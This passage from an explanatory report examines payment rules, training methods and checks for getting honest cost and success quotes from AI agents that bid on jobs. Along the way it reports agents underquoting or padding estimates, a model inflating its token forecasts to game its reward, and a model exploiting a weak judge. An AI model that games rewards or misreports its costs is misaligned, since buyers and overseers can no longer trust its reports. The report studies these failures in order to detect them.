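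Laffont and Tirole's solution for cost estimates is to let the runner-up's estimate affect the winner's fee. In the menu above, the buyer could give the job to the agent with the lowest estimate and subtract from its fee the fee that the second-lowest estimate would have earned. An agent that expects a cost of 100 and beats a rival's estimate of 120 then earns 25 − 16 = 9. If the rival instead estimates 90, which would have earned a fee of 30.25, the agent could win by quoting 80, but it would earn 24 − 30.25, a loss of 6.25. As in a second-price auction, the extra jobs an agent wins by underquoting are ones on which it expects to lose money.

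The rule works only if the agent gains nothing else by winning. If the job would also bring 10 in future business, quoting 80 would earn the agent 3.75, so it would underquote. The rule also doesn't prevent the winner's curse when the agents' costs have a common part.

### Paying for what happened

Porter and colleagues apply the same idea to jobs that may fail. Each agent reports its cost and its chance of success, and the buyer picks the agent whose report implies the highest average value. The winner's payment is

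(the job's value to the buyer if it succeeds, otherwise 0) − (the best average value that any other agent offered).

In their example, agent 3 wins and agent 2 offers the next-best value, 110. Agent 3 receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays the buyer 110 if it fails. After its cost of 60, it earns 19 on average. If agent 1 falsely claimed it was certain to succeed, it would win, but it would receive 81 if it succeeded and pay 129 if it failed, losing 54 on average. The payment formula doesn't include the winner's own claims, so an agent that wins only by exaggerating should expect to lose money.

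The buyer ends up with 110 whether or not agent 3 succeeds. If agent 3 honestly estimated its chance of success at 90% when it was 60%, the operator would lose 44 on average and the buyer would lose nothing. This protection is the rule's main attraction for a buyer worried about overconfident agents.

The operator takes on a great deal of risk in return. With the cost of the attempt included, agent 3 gains 40 nine times in ten and loses 170 otherwise. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings show in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* that the method works only if agents are neutral toward this risk, but the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were not. An agent that gives losses 2.33 times as much weight as gains, as in the earlier example, would turn down agent 3's job even though the job is profitable on average.

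Porter and colleagues also assume that each agent knows its own cost and chance of success, that agents succeed or fail independently, and that the buyer can tell whether the work succeeded. A project that needs several agents can also cost the buyer more than it is worth. Suppose two pieces of work are worth 3 together and nothing apart, only one agent can do each, and either agent's cost could be 0 or 2. If both costs are 0, a truthful rule that always makes the efficient choice must pay each agent at least 2, so the buyer pays at least 4 for work worth 3. When one agent's work can start only after another's succeeds, an agent is sure to do best by being honest only if the other agents are honest too.

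#### Uncertain running time

In *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time*, Conitzer and Vidali (2014) consider agents that don't know how long a job will take but know how likely they are to finish it in each period. The buyer can switch the job from one agent to another until one finishes, which resembles trying several AI agents in turn.

If payments depend only on the machines' reports, a machine can earn more by exaggerating. In one example, a machine raises its stated chance of finishing in the first period from 40% to 50%. The schedule stays the same, but the machine now appears to save the others more work, so its payment rises. It could also collect the payment without running.

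Basing payments on actual running times solves both problems. In the version that Conitzer and Vidali prefer, only the machine that finishes is paid, and it receives the cost of the further time that the other machines would have been expected to need. If they had a 10% chance of finishing in each remaining hour, they would have needed ten more hours on average, so the payment is the cost of ten hours. A machine that doesn't finish pays no fine but must cover its own running costs.

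The proof assumes that every machine has the same known cost per hour, acts only to maximize its average profit, and becomes no more likely to finish the longer it runs. Honesty also depends on the other machines being honest. If one machine moves ahead in the schedule by overstating its chances, a more capable machine may also have to exaggerate to regain its place.

#### Repaying verified costs

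In *Algorithmic mechanism design*, Nisan and Ronen introduced the term "mechanism with verification" for rules that let the buyer observe the work before paying, and applied the idea to task scheduling. Porter and colleagues adapted one of these rules to jobs that may fail. Under their rule, the buyer repays the winner's actual cost and gives every agent, including the losers, a small share of the value the work produced after costs.

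With a 5% share, agent 1 receives 6.45 on average if agent 3 does the job. If agent 1 lied to get the job itself, it would receive only 3.75. Losses are also much smaller than under the rule with fines, since agent 3 would lose only 3 if it failed.

The incentive to be honest is correspondingly weak. Agent 1 loses only 2.70 by lying, so lying would be worthwhile if it earned the agent a good rating worth 3. The operator also has little reason to economize, because it bears only five cents of each extra dollar spent on tokens. The rule also requires that the buyer can verify the cost and that the agents expect one another to be honest.

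Verification catches underestimates of effort more reliably than overestimates. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, note that a machine can understate its speed by running slowly on purpose, but may be unable to overstate it because it can't run faster than its true maximum. Similarly, an agent that forecasts too few tokens can't finish the same work without exceeding its forecast, but one that forecasts too many can hide the error by using up the extra tokens.

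### Scoring auctions

Bajari and Lewis observe that public buyers usually give contracts to the lowest qualified bidder, even when the public also cares how soon the work is done. Buyers who care about more than price can use a scoring auction, which the economist Yeon-Koo Che analyzed in 1993. The buyer announces in advance how much each quality is worth, bidders offer a price and a level of quality, and the best score wins.

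Suppose each day of delay costs the buyer $5. An offer's score is its price plus $5 per promised day, and the lowest score wins. An agent can finish in two days at a cost of $40 or in four days at a cost of $34. Priced at cost, these offers would score 50 and 54, so the agent offers two days. A second-score rule lets the winner charge the price that raises its score to the next-best score. If that score is 58, the agent charges $48.

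The agent could also promise to finish in one day and take two. The false promise would raise its price to $53, a gain of $5 if there were no penalty. A late charge of $5 a day removes that gain. Each promise that affects the score therefore needs a matching charge for breaking it. The live MarketBench trial had no such charge for claims about success, so its score rewarded confidence. Paying for delivered quality can help clients even without a scoring auction, as it did in AI-Work.

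Che also found that a buyer can save money by giving quality less weight than it is really worth, because this reduces the profit of the most efficient firms. Che assumes that each firm knows its own costs, and that the buyer can measure quality and sticks to the announced rule. A buyer can easily measure whether an agent finished in two days, but it is hard to measure whether the agent left the code easy to maintain, so the agent may neglect maintainability to improve its score elsewhere.

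### Padding, wasted tokens and unpaid charges

A rule that punishes overruns can lead agents to pad their estimates instead. Weitzman's scheme makes padding unprofitable on a single job, because an agent that expects a cost of 100 and estimates 120 pays 8 more than if it had estimated honestly. When jobs repeat, though, an agent can lose money by finishing under its estimate. Suppose it estimates 100, finishes for 80, and earns 4 for the saving. If the buyer then treats 80 as the normal cost and cuts the next flat fee by 5, the agent would have done better to spend the full 100. Weitzman calls this the ratchet principle. Soviet planners meant to fix the rates and tentative targets for five years at a time, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

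An agent may also waste tokens on a single job. With g at 0.2, the operator keeps only 20 cents of each dollar saved, so it will spend up to its estimate if extra testing or a longer bill is worth more to it than those 20 cents. Above the estimate, each further dollar costs the operator a full dollar, so it has a reason to stop early or skip checks. Weitzman describes the useful side of this effect in factories, where managers worked harder to reach their own targets, which made the targets more reliable. In delegated work, a cost that matches the estimate may instead mean that the agent padded the job or cut it short.

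Charges also have no effect if the operator can't or won't pay them. If agent 1 could collect 81 on success and ignore the fine of 129 on failure, it would gain 10.50 on average by claiming certain success, instead of losing 54. A deposit of at least 21 would remove that profit, but a deposit of only 21 would leave the buyer with most of the loss from a failure.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, note that language-model agents often exist for only one task, so penalizing the agent itself achieves nothing. They propose contracts with hard limits that stop the agent when it reaches its budget. Stating the budget in the prompt is not enough, because models often exceed tight limits. A hard limit protects the buyer from an unlimited bill, but it doesn't ensure that the original estimate is honest.

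### Whether language models respond to these rules

Even when honest reporting is an agent's best strategy, the agent has to recognize this or believe someone who says so. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching markets, where participants rank the partners they want and a fixed procedure pairs them up without using prices. The agents acted as job seekers, students or parents, with five participants on each side. Each agent knew everyone's true preferences, read an explanation of the procedure and submitted a ranking.

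| Procedure | Honesty always best? | Honest models | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

Under deferred acceptance, an employer holds its best applicant so far but can still switch to a better one, so applicants lose nothing by trying for their favorite first. The efficiency-adjusted version gives some applicants better places, but an applicant can occasionally gain by submitting a false ranking. In random serial dictatorship, participants choose in a random order. The figures for people come from earlier experiments, and the ones on random serial dictatorship used different instructions.

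The models also responded to rules that did not reward honesty. Under the Boston mechanism, once used to assign school places in that city, every acceptance is final, so a student who fails to get a popular first choice may find the second choice already full. The models often submitted false rankings under it, and many of those that did got a better match. They were worse at exploiting efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, where false rankings often backfired.

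Models still did not always report honestly under procedures proven to make honesty the best strategy. Top trading cycles, in which participants in effect swap their priorities, is one such procedure, but Gemini was honest under it only about 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models either misunderstood the complicated rules or reasoned too cleverly about them. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the same kind of market involved jobs instead of schools or nurseries. The model ran with reasoning switched off, so newer models that reason before answering may do better.

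Some agents named the procedures and the best strategies for them, although the prompts had given neither, so they may have been recalling textbook results instead of working out the incentives. Recall would help with a standard second-price auction, which textbooks also cover, but less with a new scheme that has three different rates. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers make use of this by publishing explanations of their rules for models to learn from.

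The experiment gave each agent its true preferences, so an agent could answer honestly just by copying a list. But an agent that quotes for a repair first has to work out its expected cost, and no payment rule can make it report a figure it doesn't have.

Operators also need to retest their agents after changing the underlying model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* warns that an upgrade could change how truthfully an agent bids, and that the change could go unnoticed because the auction may still pick the right winner.

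Finally, the operator, not the agent, receives the fee and pays the charge. A payment rule therefore affects the agent's quotes only if the operator explains the rule to the agent, or trains or selects the agent based on what it earns under that rule.

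## Training agents to give honest estimates

Training has to correct both inaccurate estimates and quotes that fall below the agent's own estimate. One agent expects the billing repair to cost $8, quotes $8 and spends $12. Another expects it to cost $12 and still quotes $8. Training agents to estimate accurately corrects only the first fault. It may even help the second agent underquote, because an agent that knows its cost can work out how far below it to bid.

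### Rewarding an accurate forecast of success

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned more reward more likely. Reasoning models usually earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident mistake costs no more than a doubtful one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a score for confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer, states the probability q that the answer is correct, and then receives

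c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The second term is the Brier score. A correct answer given with 95% confidence earns almost 1, and a wrong one given with the same confidence loses 0.90. At 20% confidence, a correct answer earns only 0.36, but a wrong one loses just 0.04.

A model trained this way might seem to have a reason to fail on purpose, since a certain failure is easy to forecast. But if the true chance of success is p, the best forecast is also p, and the average reward is then

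p − p(1 − p) = p².

A deliberate failure therefore gets a reward of 0, while an honest attempt with an even chance of success averages 0.25. Some other scoring rules would not prevent deliberate failure. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it would subtract 0.69 from the even-chance attempt's average reward of 0.5, leaving −0.19, so the model would do better to answer wrongly and forecast certain failure. Damani and colleagues prove that a version of their reward works for any proper rule whose penalty has an upper limit.

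They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from different paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table shows the results on similar questions and on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

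| Training reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on new tasks. Adding the confidence score to the reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from extra thought about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to judge the answers had an error of 0.07, so an operator could keep its agent unchanged and train a second model to forecast,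 if it can afford to run both.

The loss of accuracy can be larger. In a similar experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% without the examples to 43.8% with them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLCR noticeably lowered accuracy on a set of competition problems, and argues that the pressure to be cautious interferes with learning to reason. It proposes training reasoning and confidence separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to limit the loss by also using the model's confidence in its reasoning.

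In RLCR, the model states its confidence after working out an answer, whereas a bidder has to forecast before it starts. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains on the gap between a forecast made beforehand and the result. It reports gains in performance and calibration, including on a multi-step personal-assistant task.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extended the method to longer tasks. At every step, an agent running on a version of Qwen2.5-7B chose an action and stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task, and during training each forecast was scored against the final result of its attempt. On household tasks in a text-based game, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

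Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, which doesn't help a buyer decide which jobs to give it. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara's results for the first step are more relevant to quoting. In one test, the untrained agent gave the same first forecast, exactly 50%, for all 64 tasks. Training raised discrimination at that step, meaning how well the forecasts separated successes from failures, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Training did not make the agent better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, but this matters less for a quote, which comes before any attempt.

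### Training on cost

A forecast of cost needs a different score, because the result is an amount and not a success or failure. One option is the quantile loss, which charges different rates for forecasts that are too low and too high:

τ × (cost − forecast) if the forecast is too low,

(1 − τ) × (forecast − cost) if it is too high.

Here τ is the share of jobs that the forecast should cover. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains, citing a 1978 result by Koenker and Bassett, that the forecast with the lowest average loss covers that share.

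Suppose a job is equally likely to cost $4, $6, $8, $10 or $22, and the operator sets τ to 0.75. The penalty is then 75 cents for each dollar of underestimate and 25 cents for each dollar of overestimate.

| Forecast | Average loss |
|---|---|
| $6 | 3.40 |
| $8 | 2.70 |
| $10 | 2.40 |
| $12 | 2.50 |

Training would push the forecast toward $10, which in this example is also the average cost. If τ were one half, training would instead push the forecast toward the median, $8, and an agent that quoted that amount as a fixed price would lose an average of $2 per job.

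Unlike Weitzman's bonus scheme, the quantile loss gives an agent no reason to economize.

An operator can use its own logs as training data, since they record what the agent spent on each job. *TokenCast* does this with a collection of 11,712 recorded runs, but it trains small statistical models rather than the agent. Before work began, the models' 90% ranges contained the actual token use 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges, though the models' ranges were about twice as wide. The models' single-figure forecasts at that stage were, on average, about 2% less accurate than those of the best competing method, and their large gains came only after work had started. The logs were therefore more useful for estimating the uncertainty in a quote than for predicting the cost itself.

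Lin and colleagues trained the language model itself to forecast how many more tokens it would need. On box-pushing puzzles, supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. The model had more trouble predicting a range for the remaining tokens. Its ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model either declared every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

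Results on other tasks varied widely. After training, the model's ranges for spending in the simulated warehouse contained the true figure 78.5% of the time, but on software bugs it produced no ranges that Lin and colleagues could score. Of these tasks, software repair is the closest to the work that agents now bid for, so training a model to forecast its own costs is far from ready to be used for quotes.

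### Training an agent to stay within its quote

An operator can also prevent overruns by training its agent to keep to a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to operate simulated apps within a limit on tokens, steps or calls to the apps. Each model saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, the larger model completed 37% of its tasks within a limit of 36 steps.

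After training, the agents succeeded within budget more often and exceeded the limit less often. Three of the trained versions also made more calls per step when they had fewer steps, averaging about 1.9 with 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The gains carried over to budgets the agents had not seen, to harder tasks and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

One version of the penalty gave an agent no reward if it exceeded the budget, even if it completed the task. Another subtracted a point for exceeding the budget, so an unfinished job within budget scored better than a finished job over budget. The harsher penalty generally produced the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method, compared with 3.3 for the milder one. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains search agents in a similar way to answer within a set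 number of searches.

Keeping to a quote does not make it an honest estimate, since an agent can avoid an overrun by delivering unfinished work.

*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to forecast how many tokens it would need for a mathematics problem and then solve it. The reward was higher if the solution's length was close enough to the forecast, and correct solutions received the most at the lower end of the permitted range. With a tolerance of 50%, a correct solution forecast at 1,000 tokens received the highest reward if it took 500. The model learned to exploit this by inflating its forecasts.

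With a fixed tolerance of 20%, the model instead cut its reasoning too short and solved only 10.0% of a set of competition problems. When Li and colleagues started with a very loose tolerance and tightened it steadily during training, the model solved 21.1%, close to the original model's 22.2%, with solutions less than a third as long.

### Training an agent to report what it expects

These methods don't address an agent that knows its cost but quotes less. One proposal is to ask the agent for the same estimate twice, once for internal planning and once as part of a bid, and penalize any difference. If the agent estimates that a job will take 800,000 tokens when planning but 400,000 when bidding, the difference is due to something other than the job.

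The agent could avoid this penalty by giving 400,000 both times, so training would also have to score the planning estimate against the actual cost. Both requests should contain the same information about the job, because news of a rival's quote can be a good reason to revise an estimate. The penalty should apply only to the estimate, since an operator may choose to give a discount. Even then, an agent might learn to recognize the paired questions and be honest only when it sees them. The calibration and cost experiments above had no contract at stake, so they could not test this idea.

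Another approach is to reward honest reporting separately from success. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. A separate judge scores only the confession's honesty, and nothing the model admits changes the score for its main answer. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep the gains.

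In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. The researchers also tried a weak judge that the model could fool. The model increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

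For a bid, the second output could state the cost the agent expected and whether the quote was lower. This is also a proposal, since OpenAI trained its model to report instructions it had broken rather than cost estimates. Unlike with an ordinary confession, an operator could later compare the reported expectations with actual costs over many jobs to check whether they were reasonable. But an agent that sincerely expects too low a cost will not report that its quote is too low. Similarly, OpenAI found that most missed confessions occurred because the model was confused or unaware of its mistake.

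Some evidence suggests that training in honest reporting carries over from one subject to another. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also admitted to hidden goals. Its own method trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the model does its main work, so the training can't make the model worse at that work.

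A model's confession can be false, however. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An operator that punished every confessed low bid could therefore punish honest ones.

### How an agent could get around the training

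An agent can improve its forecasting score by choosing predictable work. On jobs that succeed half the time, even an honest forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while on jobs that succeed 95% of the time it can score 0.05. Developers can avoid this in training by assigning the tasks. Damani and Hathidara both used a method that compares several attempts at the same task, so an easy task raises the scores of the whole group and gives no attempt an advantage. When agents choose their own jobs, a buyer can compare each agent's score with the score a constant forecast would get on the same jobs. Choosing predictable work may also benefit the buyer if the agent declines jobs it can't judge.

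An agent can also waste tokens to match a forecast that was too high. SelfBudgeter discourages this by penalizing forecasts that exceed the length of a correct solution the model produced before training. A cleaner approach is to train on forecasts for runs already recorded, as Lin and colleagues did, so that the forecast can't affect the cost. However, the recorded runs go out of date when the operator changes the model or its tools.

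Calibration is harder to achieve on new kinds of work. In Damani's experiment, a calibration error of 0.21 remained on new tasks. If an operator is paid only on success and each attempt costs $8, an agent with that error might forecast 80% success but achieve 59%, and so quote $10 when it needs $13.56 to break even. Lin and colleagues found that only 17% to 36% of the reward for good cost forecasts carried over to another task. A small amount of new data may be enough to fix this. On an unfamiliar set of tasks, *TokenCast*'s errors during a run were 31% to 47% larger than those of the agents' own forecasts, but 15% to 18% smaller after it had learned from 20 of the new tasks. Most of the experiments that trained a model to forecast used models with about 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how well the largest current models would carry their calibration over.

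The remaining objection is that this training depends on the operator wanting an honest agent. An operator that bills by the token gains nothing by correcting low forecasts that win jobs. An operator that works for a fixed price has a good reason to train accurate private estimates, but it can still let the agent tell buyers something else. A model's developer could train honest reporting before any operator gets the model, as OpenAI has begun to do, but an operator could weaken that training with its own. Operators will profit from training for candor only if false estimates lose them money or future jobs, which requires buyers to be able to detect those estimates.

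## How quotes can be checked before award and after delivery

Before awarding a job, a buyer can ask the agent to explain a low quote and compare the quote with other evidence. After delivery, the buyer can compare the quote with the bill. A single comparison is weak evidence, but a long enough record can show whether an agent's quotes are reliable.

### Rules on suspiciously low bids

Article 69 of EU Directive 2014/24 requires public buyers to ask a bidder for an explanation when its bid appears abnormally low. The bidder can point to its production method, its technical solution, unusually favorable conditions or the originality of its offer. The buyer may reject the bid only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for the low price. It must reject the bid if the price is low because the bidder breaks environmental, social or labor law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that buyers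 can't skip the request for an explanation.

This procedure would suit AI agents, because a low quote often has an innocent cause. The agent that quoted $6 in the billing example might run on a model that uses far fewer tokens than its rivals' models. But an agent can write a persuasive explanation for any figure in seconds, so the buyer should ask for evidence that can be checked, such as the model's name, its price per token and the bills for similar jobs.

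Article 69 doesn't say how low a price has to be to count as abnormal. Megremis's *Abnormally Low Tenders* notes that no commonly accepted definition exists and recommends that buyers put a standard test in their tender documents. Abnormally low prices are harder to detect when one contract covers both design and construction, because the buyer has no detailed design to estimate the cost from. A company that posts a bug report has the same problem, because nobody knows what the repair involves until someone finds the fault.

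A simple test would flag any bid more than 20% below the average of all the bids. With five honest agents, a true cost of 100 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 20, it would flag the lowest bid in almost six tenders out of ten. It would also miss a bias that all the agents share. Such a flag is a good reason to ask for an explanation, as Article 69 requires, but not to reject a bid.

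Bidders can also cut their prices so far that price no longer separates them. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Public Procurement* describes an Italian tender in which several bidders offered to cut their fee by 100%, and the buyer drew lots. Italian law forbids public buyers to award contracts for standardized services on price alone if labor makes up at least half of the contract's value. An adviser to the Court of Justice has recommended that the court allow such laws. Agents on metered billing could tie in a similar way by all forecasting almost nothing, because they are paid for actual use regardless of the forecast.

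The European rules may soon change. *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, from the European Commission, describes a September 2026 plan to simplify public purchasing, which accounts for around 15% of the EU's GDP. A single regulation would replace the three main procurement directives, including the one that contains Article 69, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*.

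The US Federal Acquisition Regulation, as it stood before its current overhaul, defined "buying-in" as offering a price below expected cost and planning to recover the loss through change orders or overpriced follow-on contracts. It did not ban such offers, but it required officials to make sure that the supplier could not recover the loss, for example by getting prices for later work as part of the original bid. A company hiring an agent could similarly ask for the price of likely changes before it picks a winner.

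The same regulation required a "cost realism" analysis for contracts that reimburse the supplier's costs. Officials reviewed each bidder's estimate, worked out the probable cost and compared the bids on that figure. A contract with metered billing is of this kind. If one agent forecasts $6 and another $9, but the buyer estimates their probable costs at $12 and $9, the buyer should choose the second. On fixed-price contracts, officials could use the analysis to judge the risk of poor performance, but could not adjust the price.

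### Auctions that reward the average bid

Some public buyers have tried to discourage undercutting by choosing the bid closest to the average. If five agents honestly submit their estimates, the winner's estimate is not systematically low, which avoids the winner's curse. But the rule also removes the reward for having low costs, and bidders do best by guessing what the others will bid.

Evidence from Italy suggests a trade-off between average-price and first-price auctions. The economist Francesco Decarolis examined the issue in *When the Highest Bidder Loses the Auction* (2009) and later studied Italian buyers that replaced average-price auctions with first-price auctions and weak screening of the winners. Winning bids fell, but cost overruns grew.

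In May 2016, Korea introduced average-price scoring for most local public construction contracts of at least 30 billion won, which had previously gone to the lowest bidder that passed a screening. The aim was to reduce renegotiation and overruns. Winning bids rose by about 7.5% of the buyer's secret maximum price, or nearly 1.9 billion won on an average contract, relative to bids on smaller contracts that kept a lowest-price rule. The reform had no detectable effect on the number of contract changes or on cost overruns in the first year.

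Korean buyers screened bidders before and after the reform, so the average-price rule may have had little left to prevent. But the screening was not strict, since earlier research on central government contracts found that almost every qualified bidder received full marks on criteria other than price. A modest reduction in overruns would also have been hard to detect, because costs rose in the first year by an average of only 0.4% of the maximum price, with a standard deviation of 8%.

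An average-price auction would work worse for AI agents, because an operator can enter many copies of the same agent. If five rivals bid $10 and one operator enters fifteen copies at $14, the average is $13 and the operator wins at $14. To use this kind of auction, a marketplace would have to know which accounts belong to the same operator.

### A second estimate or a trial run

A buyer can also get an independent estimate, most cheaply from another language model. But all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their token use on most bugs, so a second model might well approve a quote that is far too low. Records of what similar jobs cost are a better check. The models in *TokenCast*, trained on such records, gave more reliable ranges than the agents did, and a buyer could use such a range to decide which quotes need an explanation.

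A short trial run gives evidence about the job itself at a low price. Because an agent rereads its growing record in every round, the first ten rounds of a 40-round job use only about 7% of the tokens. A buyer who multiplies the bill for those rounds by four will therefore get only about 27% of the true total. The buyer also has to guess how many rounds remain, and agents are bad at forecasting that even partway through a job.

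Trial runs are more useful when the buyer has many similar jobs. A company with 200 bugs could have each agent quote for and fix ten of them, then compare the bills with the quotes. Ten jobs are enough to detect an agent that typically quotes half of what it spends, but not one that quotes 20% too little. Because the buyer assigns the trial jobs instead of awarding them to the lowest bidder, selection by price doesn't distort the result. An operator that knows it is on trial can still take more care than it will later, or pay part of the computing bill itself.

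### A ledger of quotes and costs

After delivery, the buyer or the marketplace can record the outcome in a ledger that tracks each version of an agent (its model, tools and instructions) separately. For each job, they should record the quote and its unit, the type of contract, the number of rivals, any change the buyer made to the job, the final bill and whether the work passed. Without a record of the buyer's changes, overruns that buyers caused would count against the agents. Under a fixed price, the buyer doesn't see the operator's cost, so the only signs of underquoting in the ledger are requests for more money, abandoned jobs and later defects.

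A convenient measure of a quote's error is the natural logarithm of the ratio of actual cost to quoted cost. It is zero when the quote was exactly right, 0.69 when the job cost twice the quote and −0.69 when it cost half. One job that costs ten times its quote affects the average of these logarithms much less than it would affect an average of errors in dollars.

If the ledger is used to average this error over the jobs an agent has won, even an honest agent will look as if it underquotes, because it tends to win the jobs it has underestimated. Suppose the errors in an agent's record have a standard deviation of 0.8. Part of that is luck in how a run goes, which doesn't affect who wins. If luck alone has a standard deviation of a third, as the run-to-run differences found by Bai and colleagues imply, the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.73. The table shows what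 an honest agent's record would look like if all bidders faced the same cost, made independent errors and quoted their own estimates.

| Bidders | Average log error on jobs won | Typical cost as a multiple of the quote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 3.1 |

A buyer who dismissed every agent whose jobs typically cost twice the quote would dismiss honest agents in any busy market. An agent with more rivals would also look less honest than an identical agent with fewer.

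One remedy is for the buyer to subtract the figure in the table from the agent's average, but this requires knowing how strongly the bidders' errors correlate. If the correlation is 0.75, the right correction with five bidders is 0.42 instead of 0.85, and a buyer who subtracts 0.85 will clear an agent whose quotes are a third too low.

It is safer for the ledger to include quotes on jobs the agent lost. If an agent quoted $9 and the rival that won the job finished it for $12, the buyer can compare the two figures. An honest agent's errors should average zero over all the jobs it bid on. This works only if the agents would have had similar costs, so the buyer may have to adjust for an agent that usually spends more or less than its rivals. The buyer also needs to see the winner's cost.

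A buyer could avoid selection entirely by awarding some jobs at random, but this is slow. If one job in twenty goes to a randomly chosen bidder and five agents bid, each agent gets, on average, one such job in every hundred.

### How many jobs it takes

Even with selection removed, the ledger needs many jobs. The usual formula is

number of jobs = (2.8 × σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the log errors and δ is the bias that the buyer wants to detect. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias and a 5% chance of accusing an unbiased agent. With σ = 0.8, the results are as follows.

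| Bias | Typical cost above the quote | Jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | about 500 |
| 0.2 | 22% | about 125 |
| 0.4 | 49% | about 31 |
| 0.69 | 100% | about 10 |

A company that gives an agent ten jobs a month would need a year to detect a bias of 0.2, and the operator may have replaced the model by then. A marketplace that combines the records of all its buyers could detect it in days. But it would also be testing many agents at once, and should expect to wrongly accuse about five of every hundred honest ones.

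When an operator releases a new version, the ledger can start from the old version's record and give it less weight as new results arrive. If the old version had a bias of 0.2 and its record counts as 30 jobs, then after the new version completes 30 jobs with an average error of zero, its estimated bias is 0.1. This is reasonable if the versions are similar, but misleading if the operator has switched to a very different model.

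Quotes can fall short of costs even when the average log error is zero. If the log errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.8, jobs cost 38% more than their quotes on average, because a few large overruns outweigh the savings on many other jobs. A buyer on metered billing should also compare total bills with total quotes, although that comparison takes longer to become reliable because large overruns are rare.

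### Telling error from intent

A ledger can show that an agent's quotes are too low, but not why. To find out, a buyer or marketplace can ask fresh copies of the agent to estimate the same job, giving each copy the same information and changing only the stakes. The table shows possible estimates for a job that needs 800,000 tokens.

| What the agent is told | Honest error | Deliberate underquoting |
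|---|---|---|
| The estimate is for planning only | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Lowest estimate wins, buyer pays any overrun | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Lowest estimate wins, operator pays any overrun | 400,000 | closer to 800,000 |

As with the paired questions proposed for training, the tester should ask the agent for an expected cost, not a price, and leave rivals' quotes out of the request. The tester can then vary only the contract's value. If the estimate falls as that value rises, the agent is responding to the value of the contract.

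This test needs no completed work, so a marketplace can run it before a new version wins its first job. It also needs fewer jobs than the ledger, because each job serves as its own comparison. If an agent's repeated estimates for the same job have a log standard deviation of 0.3, about 35 pairs of requests are enough to detect a drop of 0.2 in the log estimate.

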